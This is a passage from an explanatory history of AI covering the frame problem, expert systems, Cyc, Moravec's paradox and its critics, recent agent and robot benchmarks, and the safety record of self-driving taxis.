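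Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the problem for years and that much of their work was finding ways around it. They used heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising options. Lighthill objected that the intelligence in such rules came from the programmer. Sutherland thought this was beside the point, because learning how to express and combine the rules was a scientific achievement in itself. He also said that assuming heuristics could not cope with large bodies of knowledge was almost an act of faith.

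Later progress in chess supported Sutherland. Lighthill observed that the best chess programs then played only as well as experienced county club players. Alpha-beta search and faster machines eventually overcame a combinatorial explosion far larger than any in Winograd's blocks world. But a faster computer would not have helped SHRDLU with a bridge, because it would only have reached the same wrong answer sooner.

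### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a different obstacle in 1969. They tried to prove in logic that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because none of their statements guaranteed that someone who had a telephone would still have it after looking up the number. They added a statement to say so, but saw that they might need one for every pairing of an action with a changeable fact, or *m × n* statements for *n* actions and *m* facts.

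McCarthy returned to this "frame problem" in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), where he defined it as the problem of how to avoid stating everything that does not change. His example was moving and painting blocks. Suppose a robot can move or paint any of ten blocks, each with a position and a colour. That makes 20 actions and 20 facts, or 400 pairs of an action and a fact. Each action changes one fact, so 20 statements describe changes and the other 380 describe facts that stay the same, such as the position of block 7 when the robot paints block 1.

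General rules shorten the list. Four are enough here:

- moving a block changes no colours;
- moving a block does not move the others;
- painting a block moves nothing;
- painting a block does not change the colour of the others.

But the number of rules still depends on the number of kinds of action multiplied by the number of kinds of property. A household robot with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of property could need up to 100,000 rules. If its designers also wanted it to track temperature, they might have to add another 100.

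Nilsson and Fikes avoided this list in STRIPS by having the program treat anything an action did not mention as unchanged. They still had to deal with indirect effects. If the program had worked out that two boxes were next to each other and the robot then moved one of them, the old conclusion would be false even though the action never mentioned it. They therefore had the program link each such conclusion to the basic facts that supported it and discard it when one of those facts changed.

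Logicians wanted a solution within logic. Around 1980 McCarthy and Raymond Reiter developed separate methods for drawing conclusions that hold unless there is evidence against them. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that a natural way of using these methods, assuming that as little changes as possible, could go wrong. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a person. We would expect the person to die. But a logic that only minimizes changes also allows the gun to somehow become unloaded during the wait and the person to survive, because both outcomes involve the same number of unexpected changes.

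In 1991 Reiter published a neater solution for many such cases. It uses one rule for each property:

a fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false.

For instance, a block is red after an action if the action painted it red, or if it was red before and the action did not paint it another colour. The household robot would then need 1,000 rules for the properties it tracks and 100 for the conditions under which each kind of action is possible, a total of 1,100 instead of up to 100,000. This solves the problem of having too many rules, but each rule has to list every way the property can change. A programmer can do that for the colour of a toy block, but it is harder for a kitchen worktop, whose colour can also change because of spilt wine, sunlight or a hot pan.

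### Exceptions and omissions

McCarthy and Hayes also saw that their rule about telephoning had endless exceptions. The page might be missing from the phone book, someone might have inked out the number, the telephone system might be out of order, or the other person might suddenly fall ill. A programmer could add a condition for each exception and still think of more. McCarthy later called this the qualification problem. It concerns whether an action will succeed, whereas the frame problem concerns what stays the same after it does.

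The two men suggested that a rule should describe what *normally* happens, so that a program could rely on it unless it had information to the contrary. People seem to reason this way, and the logics of the 1980s made the idea precise. But such a program also has to detect when something is not normal, and nobody can give it a complete list of warning signs.

Many programs also relied on what Reiter named the closed-world assumption in 1978, treating any statement as false if they could not find it among their facts or derive it from them. In SHRDLU, a block's top counted as clear if there was no record of anything resting on it. When the user said that five blocks had been to the left of the box at an earlier moment, the program replied that there had been only four. When the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, it found no record of dropping anything and answered that it could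 not explain an event that had not happened.

These answers were reliable because the program had a complete description of the scene and only the robot could change it. But Winograd did not apply the assumption to everything. When the user asked whether one pyramid could support another, the program found no example in the scene and answered that it did not know.

The assumption is safe in chess, as it was on Winograd's table, because the program's description of its world is complete. If a chess position lists no piece on a square, the square is empty. In a kitchen, a glass behind the toaster or a guest's nut allergy may exist even though the robot has no record of it. Treating everything unrecorded as unknown would be safer, but a robot that had to rule out every unseen glass before moving its arm would never start. The robot needs a way to judge which gaps in its knowledge are worth filling.

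McCarthy made a similar point in 1980 with an old puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. He imagined someone proposing that they walk upstream and use a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but it does not rule one out. People reject this answer because they know a puzzle is supposed to contain everything relevant, whereas an actual traveller would be foolish to ignore a bridge.

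### Judging what is relevant

*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates the technical frame problem, which is about logic, from a philosophical one. Daniel Dennett illustrated the second in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but fails to work out that the bomb, which is on the same wagon, will come too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences and ignoring them, until the bomb explodes.

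A convention like the one in STRIPS would have made the robot's proof about the walls unnecessary, but it would not have led the robot to consider what else was on the wagon. Dennett argued that people usually think of the right things without first going through the wrong ones, and that nobody knew how to make a machine do the same.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that the difficulty went deeper, because almost any belief can turn out to bear on any other. He also attacked the idea that a program can simply assume that most facts stay the same. He invented a property to make the point, calling every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Turning on the refrigerator then changes a fact about every particle. Nobody would want a robot to keep track of fridgeons, but logic alone does not rule them out. The assumption that little changes works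 only after someone has chosen sensible properties for describing the world, as Winograd did for toy blocks.

Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related argument since the 1960s, most fully in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He held that skilled people do not usually follow rules, even unconsciously. A good driver or cook sees the situation as a whole, and experience makes certain features stand out. If the skill consisted of rules, the person would need further rules to decide when each one applied, and more rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought this regress ends only because people have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice in a shared world, none of which a list of facts supplies.

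Dreyfus was too sceptical about chess. Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue, which lacked a master's sense of which moves were relevant, made up for it by examining millions of irrelevant ones. He may still have been right about how masters play, and a robot in a kitchen cannot make up for the same lack by searching through millions of irrelevant options. Winograd came to agree with much of Dreyfus's criticism, and in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores he argued against the view of language and thought on which SHRDLU was based.

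### Experts in a narrow field

Lighthill had noticed that programs did well when their authors gave them a lot of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. He praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. During the 1970s and 1980s many researchers followed DENDRAL's example and built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. They chose problems for which a specialist needs only a limited range of facts, and no longer tried to make the program's world small.

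The best-known early expert system was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It had several hundred rules. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain stain), is round and grows in chains, there is fairly strong evidence, 0.7 on a scale up to 1, that it is a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from possible diagnoses and prompted the doctor for the facts it needed.

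Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN in 1979, using ten patients with meningitis. For each patient, they collected ten recommended treatments from MYCIN, five members of Stanford's medical faculty, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments without knowing where they came from, giving 80 judgements for each source.

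| Source of the treatment | Share judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Highest-scoring faculty member | 62.5% |
| Treatment the patients actually received | 57.5% |
| Lowest-scoring faculty member | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two judgements out of 80, so the test shows that a few hundred rules could match specialists on a difficult medical task, but not that MYCIN was better than the best doctors. The outside specialists rejected about a third of even the highest-scoring treatments, which suggests how much experts disagree when nothing like checkmate settles the question.

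In 1984 McCarthy gave an example of how MYCIN could fail outside its field. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of dehydration long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN did not represent a patient as a living person to whom things happen over time. A doctor using the program would supply that knowledge, and in Yu's test doctors also supplied the cases, having already decided what was worth reporting.

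MYCIN never went into routine use with patients. Companies used other expert systems profitably, but those systems had the same weakness, which researchers called brittleness. They lacked the general knowledge that human specialists fall back on in unfamiliar cases, so their reliability dropped abruptly rather than gradually, often with no sign that they had reached their limits. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a skin disease program that was given a description of a rusty car and diagnosed measles.

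### Writing down common sense

Lenat thought the solution was to supply the missing general knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and later continued it at his own company, Cycorp. His staff wrote down, in a logical language, facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things after they die. They soon found that many such statements are true only in some settings. For example, vampires do not exist in reality, but Dracula is a vampire in fiction. They therefore divided the knowledge into many separate contexts, each of which only had to be internally consistent.

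Cyc was a direct test of the idea that symbolic programs failed because their worlds were too small. By the 2010s it held more than 20 million statements and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work. Lenat had expected that by about the middle of the 1990s Cyc would know enough to learn most new things by reading. It missed that date, and its staff kept entering knowledge by hand. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that critics have judged the results harshly, given the enormous resources spent. Part of this verdict rests on disappointed expectations, since Cycorp did find paying customers and there was no accepted test of common sense for measuring Cyc's progress. Still, after several decades the project had not produced a program with a child's grasp of everyday situations. Language models later acquired a good deal of common-sense knowledge from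 text, without anyone writing it down as rules.

Supporters of the symbolic approach did not accept that its early failures had refuted it. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his response to Lighthill, McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and had not referred to any specific papers. McCarthy agreed that expert systems lacked common sense, but concluded that researchers needed better logical languages in which to express it. Winograd had noted in 1971 that SHRDLU's language-handling parts did not depend on blocks and that people had already adapted them to other subjects. Lenat thought brittleness was what one should expect from a program that knew very little, so the models were of the right kind but too small.

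Progress on the frame problem supports this reply, since logicians did find compact ways to describe change. Cyc's failure to meet Lenat's hopes is evidence against it, but inconclusive. Common sense may not consist of statements, or people may only be unable to write enough of them by hand. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued more radically that a robot could do without a detailed internal model of the world.

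In his reply to Lighthill, Sutherland had argued for building robots because people who type facts into a program have already done an enormous amount of interpretation without noticing it. He thought researchers would discover what they had overlooked only by making a machine take its information directly from the world. For example, until they tried to make computers process camera pictures of real three-dimensional scenes, they had not realized how messy the pictures were or how much work it took to find a block in one.

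## Why seeing, moving and driving took longer, 1988–2026

In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the result a shock in *The Universal Robot*. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and they often failed completely. Nearly twenty years later, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but Moravec thought roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

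He had published an explanation in 1988 in his book *Mind Children*, and the pattern became known as Moravec's paradox.

### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's explanation has five steps:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move in order to survive.
2. Over that time, natural selection organised large parts of their brains to do these things efficiently.
3. Every healthy person and most animals have these skills, so nobody regards them as an achievement.
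4. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Our brains are poorly organised for it, so it feels difficult even when the task is fairly simple.
5. Someone who builds a machine gets neither skill for free. Matching people at chess therefore takes much less work than matching them at finding and moving the chess pieces.

If this is right, the effort a task takes us is a bad measure of its difficulty. Moravec tried to measure difficulty better by the number of computer operations a task requires. In the early 1970s he had worked on programs that judged distance from pairs of pictures, and he could see that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for the job. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

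Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Moravec (1998) gives the calculation in its later form:

- The retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million for the image.
- The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions a second.
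- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10^13 calculations per second for the whole brain. Roboticists' computers at the time managed about 10^6, so on his figures they were ten million times too slow. The estimate is rough. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina, and switching between neuron count and volume changed the result tenfold.

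Moravec also predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations a second by 2020 or 2030. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Moravec was therefore about right on hardware, but much too optimistic about robots. He expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought some of them would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Moravec (1998) already counted the absence of mobile household robots as the one big exception to the book's near-term forecasts. Faster computers may have been necessary for such robots, but they were not enough.

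### Building up from sensing

Rodney Brooks used the same evolutionary history to argue that researchers should start with sensing and acting and add other abilities later. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) dates single-celled life to 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates to about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and respond to its surroundings.

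Brooks considered whether evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols too. He rejected this because mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. The dates alone don't show why reasoning took so long to appear. It might be hard to evolve, or it might just have brought most animals little benefit.

His robots had no central description of the room. "The world is its own best model," he wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail, provided the robot senses it often enough. He built up each robot's control in layers. His first robot, Allen, had three:

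- The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.
- The second layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so and sent the robot wandering.
- The third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the lower layers kept the robot from hitting anything.

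Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four simple sensors each, needed very little computing to wander, avoid obstacles and chase moving objects. Their program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

This approach avoids much of the frame problem. A robot does not have to deduce that a chair is still where it was if it can look again. But looking again shows only what is in view, and a robot can avoid a chair without knowing what chairs are for. The method's best-known commercial descendant is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner released in 2002 by iRobot, which Brooks co-founded. Vacuuming suits this kind of robot because it can bump into a table leg, turn and carry on, which a robot putting away glasses cannot do.

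Later robots also departed from Brooks's order of development. The robot model that Black and colleagues tested in new homes in 2025 was built on a model already trained on images and text from the web, so it had a great deal of second-hand knowledge before it controlled a robot. Brooks had good reason to distrust hand-coded symbols, but his argument did not account for machines that would learn from billions of pages and pictures.

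### Pressure, data and variation

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, thought Moravec's explanation was right about something important but needed revising. A skill's age alone cannot explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argued that evolution greatly improves a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it brings a large advantage. Being good at communicating brings little advantage if the rest of the species is bad at it.

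Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that the brain has a billion years of experience encoded in it. Erdil also revised this account of what evolution supplies. He estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the human genome has only about three billion letters, far too few to specify the strength of each connection. The genome can specify the general layout of the brain, some instincts and a way of learning, and the person has to learn the rest.

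At 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, the brain of a 30-year-old has done between 10^23 and 10^25 operations over about a billion (10^9) seconds of life. Erdil reckoned that the leading AI systems of 2024 used more computing than this and much more data. Since people still did many things better, their brains must have had better methods for learning them. He expected the advantage to be greatest in perception and movement, which had been evolving longest. With enough data, machines could make up for worse methods, as they did with written language.

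Erdil suggested that people misjudge how hard a skill is because they go by how much people differ at it. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as everyone else's. A skill looks easy if evolution has pushed almost everyone close to the same high standard. He drew from this a rule of thumb that the larger the gap between the typical person and the best, given equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task. He warned that the rule does not always work. In football, for example, the best players far outclass others who have trained as long, but robots still play badly.

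In December 2024 he predicted early automation of programming, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, digital art and parts of senior management. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to take longer to automate. Machines have since advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, but this only weakly supports the evolutionary part of his theory. Both fields have plenty of written material to learn from and answers that a computer can often check, and language models were already improving at both when he wrote.

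*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's ideas to about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. AI models scored each task on how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much unwritten know-how the task needs and how far the brain's methods surpass those of machines. Management and science scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least exposed. The scores correlated at 0.72 with an earlier index, but that index also relied on judgements, made by people and an AI model, and neither index recorded whether a machine could do the work.

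### Was the paradox ever true?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would require sampling from all tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plotting one against the other. He says researchers have instead chosen examples from the tasks that interest them.

Measuring the brightness of a picture is easy for people and machines, so nobody writes papers about it. Predicting hit songs is hard for both, and most serious researchers leave it alone. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. Suppose there are 100 tasks, divided equally among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. If researchers discuss all the tasks on which people and machines differ but only a fifth of the others, they will discuss 60 tasks, and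 people and machines will differ on 50 of them, compared with 50 of the original 100.

| | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 25 | 5 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for both | 25 | 5 |
| Correlation between the two kinds of difficulty | 0 | −0.67 |

The paradox appears in the last column although the full set doesn't have this pattern. This shows how the paradox could be an illusion, but it doesn't prove that it is one, because nobody knows how to count the full set of tasks or how it divides up.

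Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered an annual contest in which programs identified the main object in a photograph. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years, programs made fewer such errors than a person who had tried the same test. Narayanan adds that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind these networks in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but lacked the use of graphics chips for computing.

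This result is a serious problem for predictions, based on the paradox, that vision would stay hard. It is less of a problem for Moravec, who had said that machines would see once they had enough computing power. It also suggests that data matters more than the age of a skill. Vision is among the oldest skills animals have, yet machines caught up on this test after researchers trained them on more than a million labelled photographs. The contest also tested only a narrow part of seeing, with a fixed list of 1,000 categories and one official answer for each picture. A program could do well on it and still be unable to tell whether a glass was about to fall off a shelf.

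Narayanan also disputes the idea that reasoning is easy. Moravec had praised programs like STRIPS, which reasoned well about a room only because someone had described it for them. In law or medicine, reasoning needs the common sense that Moravec's paradox places among the hard skills. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning, and that shortages of real-world knowledge and of ways to check answers explain more than evolution does. Moravec's view is partly compatible with this, since he described reasoning as a thin veneer that works only because older knowledge supports it.

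### Two comparisons from 2026

Two research teams have since compared difficulty for people and machines directly, though neither sampled from all tasks. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave puzzles to 521 people and three AI models. They compared difficulty on 100 puzzles, 20 each from arithmetic, mazes, placing rooks on a chessboard, Minesweeper and Sudoku. All were simple enough for people and models to solve reliably, so the team compared effort instead of success. It measured people's effort by the median time they took to reach a correct answer, and the models' effort by the median number of tokens, or small pieces of text, they generated while working through a problem.

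Within a family, the puzzles that were harder for people were mostly harder for models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. But when the team pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Four made-up puzzles show how both results can be true.

| Puzzle | Person's time | Model's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easier arithmetic | 40 seconds | 200 |
| Harder arithmetic | 60 seconds | 300 |
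| Easier maze | 10 seconds | 1,000 |
| Harder maze | 20 seconds | 1,500 |

Within each family, the puzzle that takes the person longer also takes the model longer. Across families, however, Wang and colleagues found that arithmetic took people the most effort on average but took every model the least. Mazes took the models the most effort.

The contrast fits Moravec's paradox, since finding a path through a maze draws on an older skill than arithmetic does. But the pooled result depends heavily on which five families the team chose, so Narayanan's worry about selection applies here too. Response time for people and token counts for models are also different measures, and both are only proxies for difficulty. A model may write more about a maze because mazes are awkward to describe in words. The agreement within families is more solid, and it suggests that much the same features make a given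 type of puzzle hard for both people and models.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) compares people and machines on a benchmark of 108 longer computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The researchers built 31 websites to stand in for real services such as email and banking. In some tasks a new message changes the requirements halfway through, and in others the agent has to notice that information is missing and ask a simulated user for it. The researchers score each task by checking the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints.

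The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit. The same model scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original benchmark. Agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked.

The researchers then compared how difficult tasks were for people and for agents. They called a task easy for people if it would take a skilled user less than 30 minutes and hard if it would take more than two hours. They called it easy for agents if five models earned an average credit above 0.7 and hard if the average was below 0.3.

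| Difficulty for people | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Easy | 44.4% |
| Medium | 57.4% |
| Hard | 76.3% |

The percentages rise from top to bottom, so tasks that take people longer are generally harder for agents as well. If the paradox held for office work in its simplest form, the percentages would fall. The first row is the exception Moravec might have expected, since only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. In one task, an advertisement drifts across a booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent works from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

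The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers also chose the cut-off points themselves, and a task that takes longer doesn't necessarily feel harder. Still, the problem with the moving advertisement follows from how these agents work. They look, think and act in separate steps, which is safe only if the situation doesn't change in the meantime.

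### From desert races to taxis

Driving requires reacting in real time, and it provides the longest record of machines acting in the physical world outside factories. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for all but about 50 of the 2,850 miles between Pittsburgh and San Diego, or 98% of the way, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. The van still needed a driver, because a person had to take over the steering for the remaining miles.

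DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, then organised three races for vehicles with nobody on board.

| Year | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | Nobody finished. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five of 23 vehicles finished. Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours. |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | Six of 11 vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won. |

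Part of the improvement between the first two races came from machine learning. Stanley's laser scanners could detect whether the ground just ahead was flat, but their range was too short for high speeds. The software recorded how the flat ground looked on camera, then searched for similar ground further away. It kept updating this record as the desert changed, so programmers did not have to specify the colour of a dirt road in advance.

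The organisers also removed much of the unpredictability of ordinary driving. Two hours before the 2005 race, they gave each team a list of nearly 3,000 points marking the route, along with speed limits. The vehicles met no oncoming traffic. The 2007 race added junctions, parking and cars driven by people, but it had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the teams received a map of the roads beforehand. Even so, two of the robots collided.

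In 2009 Google hired several of the leading engineers from these races for the project that became Waymo. A usual measure of progress in the following years was how many miles a car drove between "disengagements", when the safety driver took control or the software handed it over. California requires companies that test there to report them. In its first report, Google listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. In 2020 Waymo reported 21 over about 629,000 miles, or one every 30,000.

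A year later Waymo's figure had dropped by nearly three quarters, to about 8,000 miles, probably in large part because the company had greatly expanded its testing, including on the crowded streets of San Francisco. A company can improve its figure by choosing quiet roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Companies also decide for themselves which events they have to report, and a cautious tap on the brake counts the same as a narrow escape. The measure is meaningless for cars without a safety driver. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has estimated that self-driving improved much more slowly than AI's work on software, but it had to rely on similar intervention data.

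Crashes are a better measure, and driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for a comparison with human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the estimates for human drivers are uncertain because people do not report every crash. But the differences are too large for those problems to explain easily, and a separate study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, also found large reductions.

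Deaths are so rare that comparing them takes much more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much in 2016. If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a car is safer than this, the chance of seeing no deaths at the human rate has to be 5% or less, so

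n = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

That assumes the cars kill nobody during the trial. The 2025 study covered about a fifth of this distance. Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that self-driving cars are "already much safer than human drivers". This claim therefore has good support for injuries in Waymo's service areas, but less for deaths or for roads elsewhere.

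### Making the road more like a board

Driverless taxis became possible largely because they operate in service areas that have been mapped in advance. Before Waymo opens an area, its cars drive around it and record the lanes, kerbs, crossings, stop signs and traffic lights. A taxi then compares what its sensors detect with this map to work out its position to within a few centimetres. The map also gives the location of the next traffic light before the light comes into view. It specifies in advance much of what the taxi would otherwise have to discover while driving, as the rules of chess specify the board.

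The company also decides which situations the cars will face. Waymo's first fully driverless public service, in 2020, covered about 50 square miles of wide, sunny suburban streets near Phoenix. By the middle of 2024 it covered 315 square miles there and 55 in San Francisco, and in November 2025 it began taking passengers on freeways. Waymo can suspend the service in bad weather, and a car that cannot interpret something can stop and get help from remote staff. A person who passes a driving test in Phoenix can legally drive in a snowstorm in Boston the next day, so the taxis have solved a narrower problem than the one human drivers face.

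The task is still not fully bounded. Maps don't show a cyclist swerving round an open car door, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Each part of the system had a procedure for a broken traffic light, but not for hundreds failing at once. The company explained that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request for confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that the replies came late.

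Machines have become good drivers, though the record does not show that driving is solved. They reached this level when engineers combined better perception with limits on where and when the cars drove, then gradually relaxed those limits. Engineers could do this because streets are public, similar to one another and worth mapping for thousands of passengers.

### Robots in other people's homes

Mapping in advance works less well for homes, because a map of one kitchen serves only one household and the contents of the cupboards change every day. Robot makers therefore need a machine that can work in unfamiliar homes.

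Black and colleagues trained versions of their robot model on data from between three and 104 homes, then tested each version in rooms that were new to it. Performance rose with the number of homes. The version trained on the most homes did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves. This encouraging result suggests that enough variety in training can remove most of the drop in performance in unfamiliar places, at least for chores the robot has practised.

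Clutter still makes household tasks harder for robots. In 2024 a team from New York University and Meta tested a robot called OK-Robot in ten homes it had not trained in, asking it to pick up objects and put them somewhere else. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, and 82.4% of the time when the team tidied the surroundings first. Tidying a room makes the task more bounded, as choosing quiet streets does for a self-driving car. Neither success rate is high enough for dependable help at home, and commercial robots still rely on people for tasks they can't do alone. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have a remote operator guide the robot through chores it did not know.

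Tests in real homes are slow and inconsistent, so researchers test most new ideas in simulators. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to measure what happens when a familiar task changes slightly. In one task, a two-armed robot at a table has to get a cube out of a cup. Altered versions keep the same goal, but the cube is stuck deep inside or the cup is fixed to the table, so the obvious method fails and the robot needs a new one.

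The team trained several robot models on 50 human demonstrations of each original task. It also tried GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without any demonstrations. The last two rows show results for a planner that was based on an older language model, GPT-4o, and received the exact position of every object.

| System | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0, the best of the trained robot models | 13.4% | 9.3% |
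| GPT-6 Astra, no demonstrations | 35.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o planner, movements always succeed | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o planner, movements by a scripted controller | 7.0% | 4.8% |

The last two rows are close to a direct test of Moravec's idea, because both use the same planning model and the same information about the scene. The robot succeeded in most of the original tasks when the simulator carried out every movement perfectly, but success fell to 7% when an ordinary controller had to produce the movements. A better controller would have made the drop smaller, but moving the objects was clearly the harder part.

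Astra's result suggests the opposite. This general-purpose model had no practice on these tasks, yet it succeeded more than twice as often as models built for robots and trained on the tasks. Its success rate fell by about a fifth on the altered versions, while π0's fell by almost a third. Lin and colleagues tested Astra only ten times on each original task because of the cost, and it never built a tower of balls. They also caution that some altered tasks need movements that the demonstrations never included, so the trained models may have lacked the physical skill as well as an understanding of what to do.

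*Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates thinking from moving in another way, using 30 simulated tasks in three groups of ten. The first group mainly tests memory and reasoning and keeps the movements simple. In the second, the robot is told what to do but has to move precisely or at the right time. The third combines both, so the result of each action determines what the robot should do next. In a cooking task, for example, the robot has to remember which ingredient comes next, add it with both arms and turn down the stove when the temperature is right.

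The best agent succeeded in 52.7% of the reasoning episodes, 39.0% of the movement episodes and 12.0% of the combined ones. If the two abilities were independent and the combined tasks needed each once, the expected success rate would be about 21% (0.527 × 0.39). The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the shortfall suggests that robots have particular trouble using the outcome of one action to choose the next. Models that turn camera images directly into movements reacted faster, but none succeeded in more than 3.6% of the combined episodes. The simulator also paused while the agent was computing its next action, an advantage it would not have in a real kitchen.

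## Learning games by trial and error, 2013–2026

A computer can simulate everything that affects the result of a chess game, whereas a simulated kitchen leaves out much of what happens in a real one. In the 2010s researchers used this to build systems that learned games mainly by playing them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward such as points or a win, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Programmers don't have to specify what makes a position good, a task that had occupied much of Deep Blue's team.

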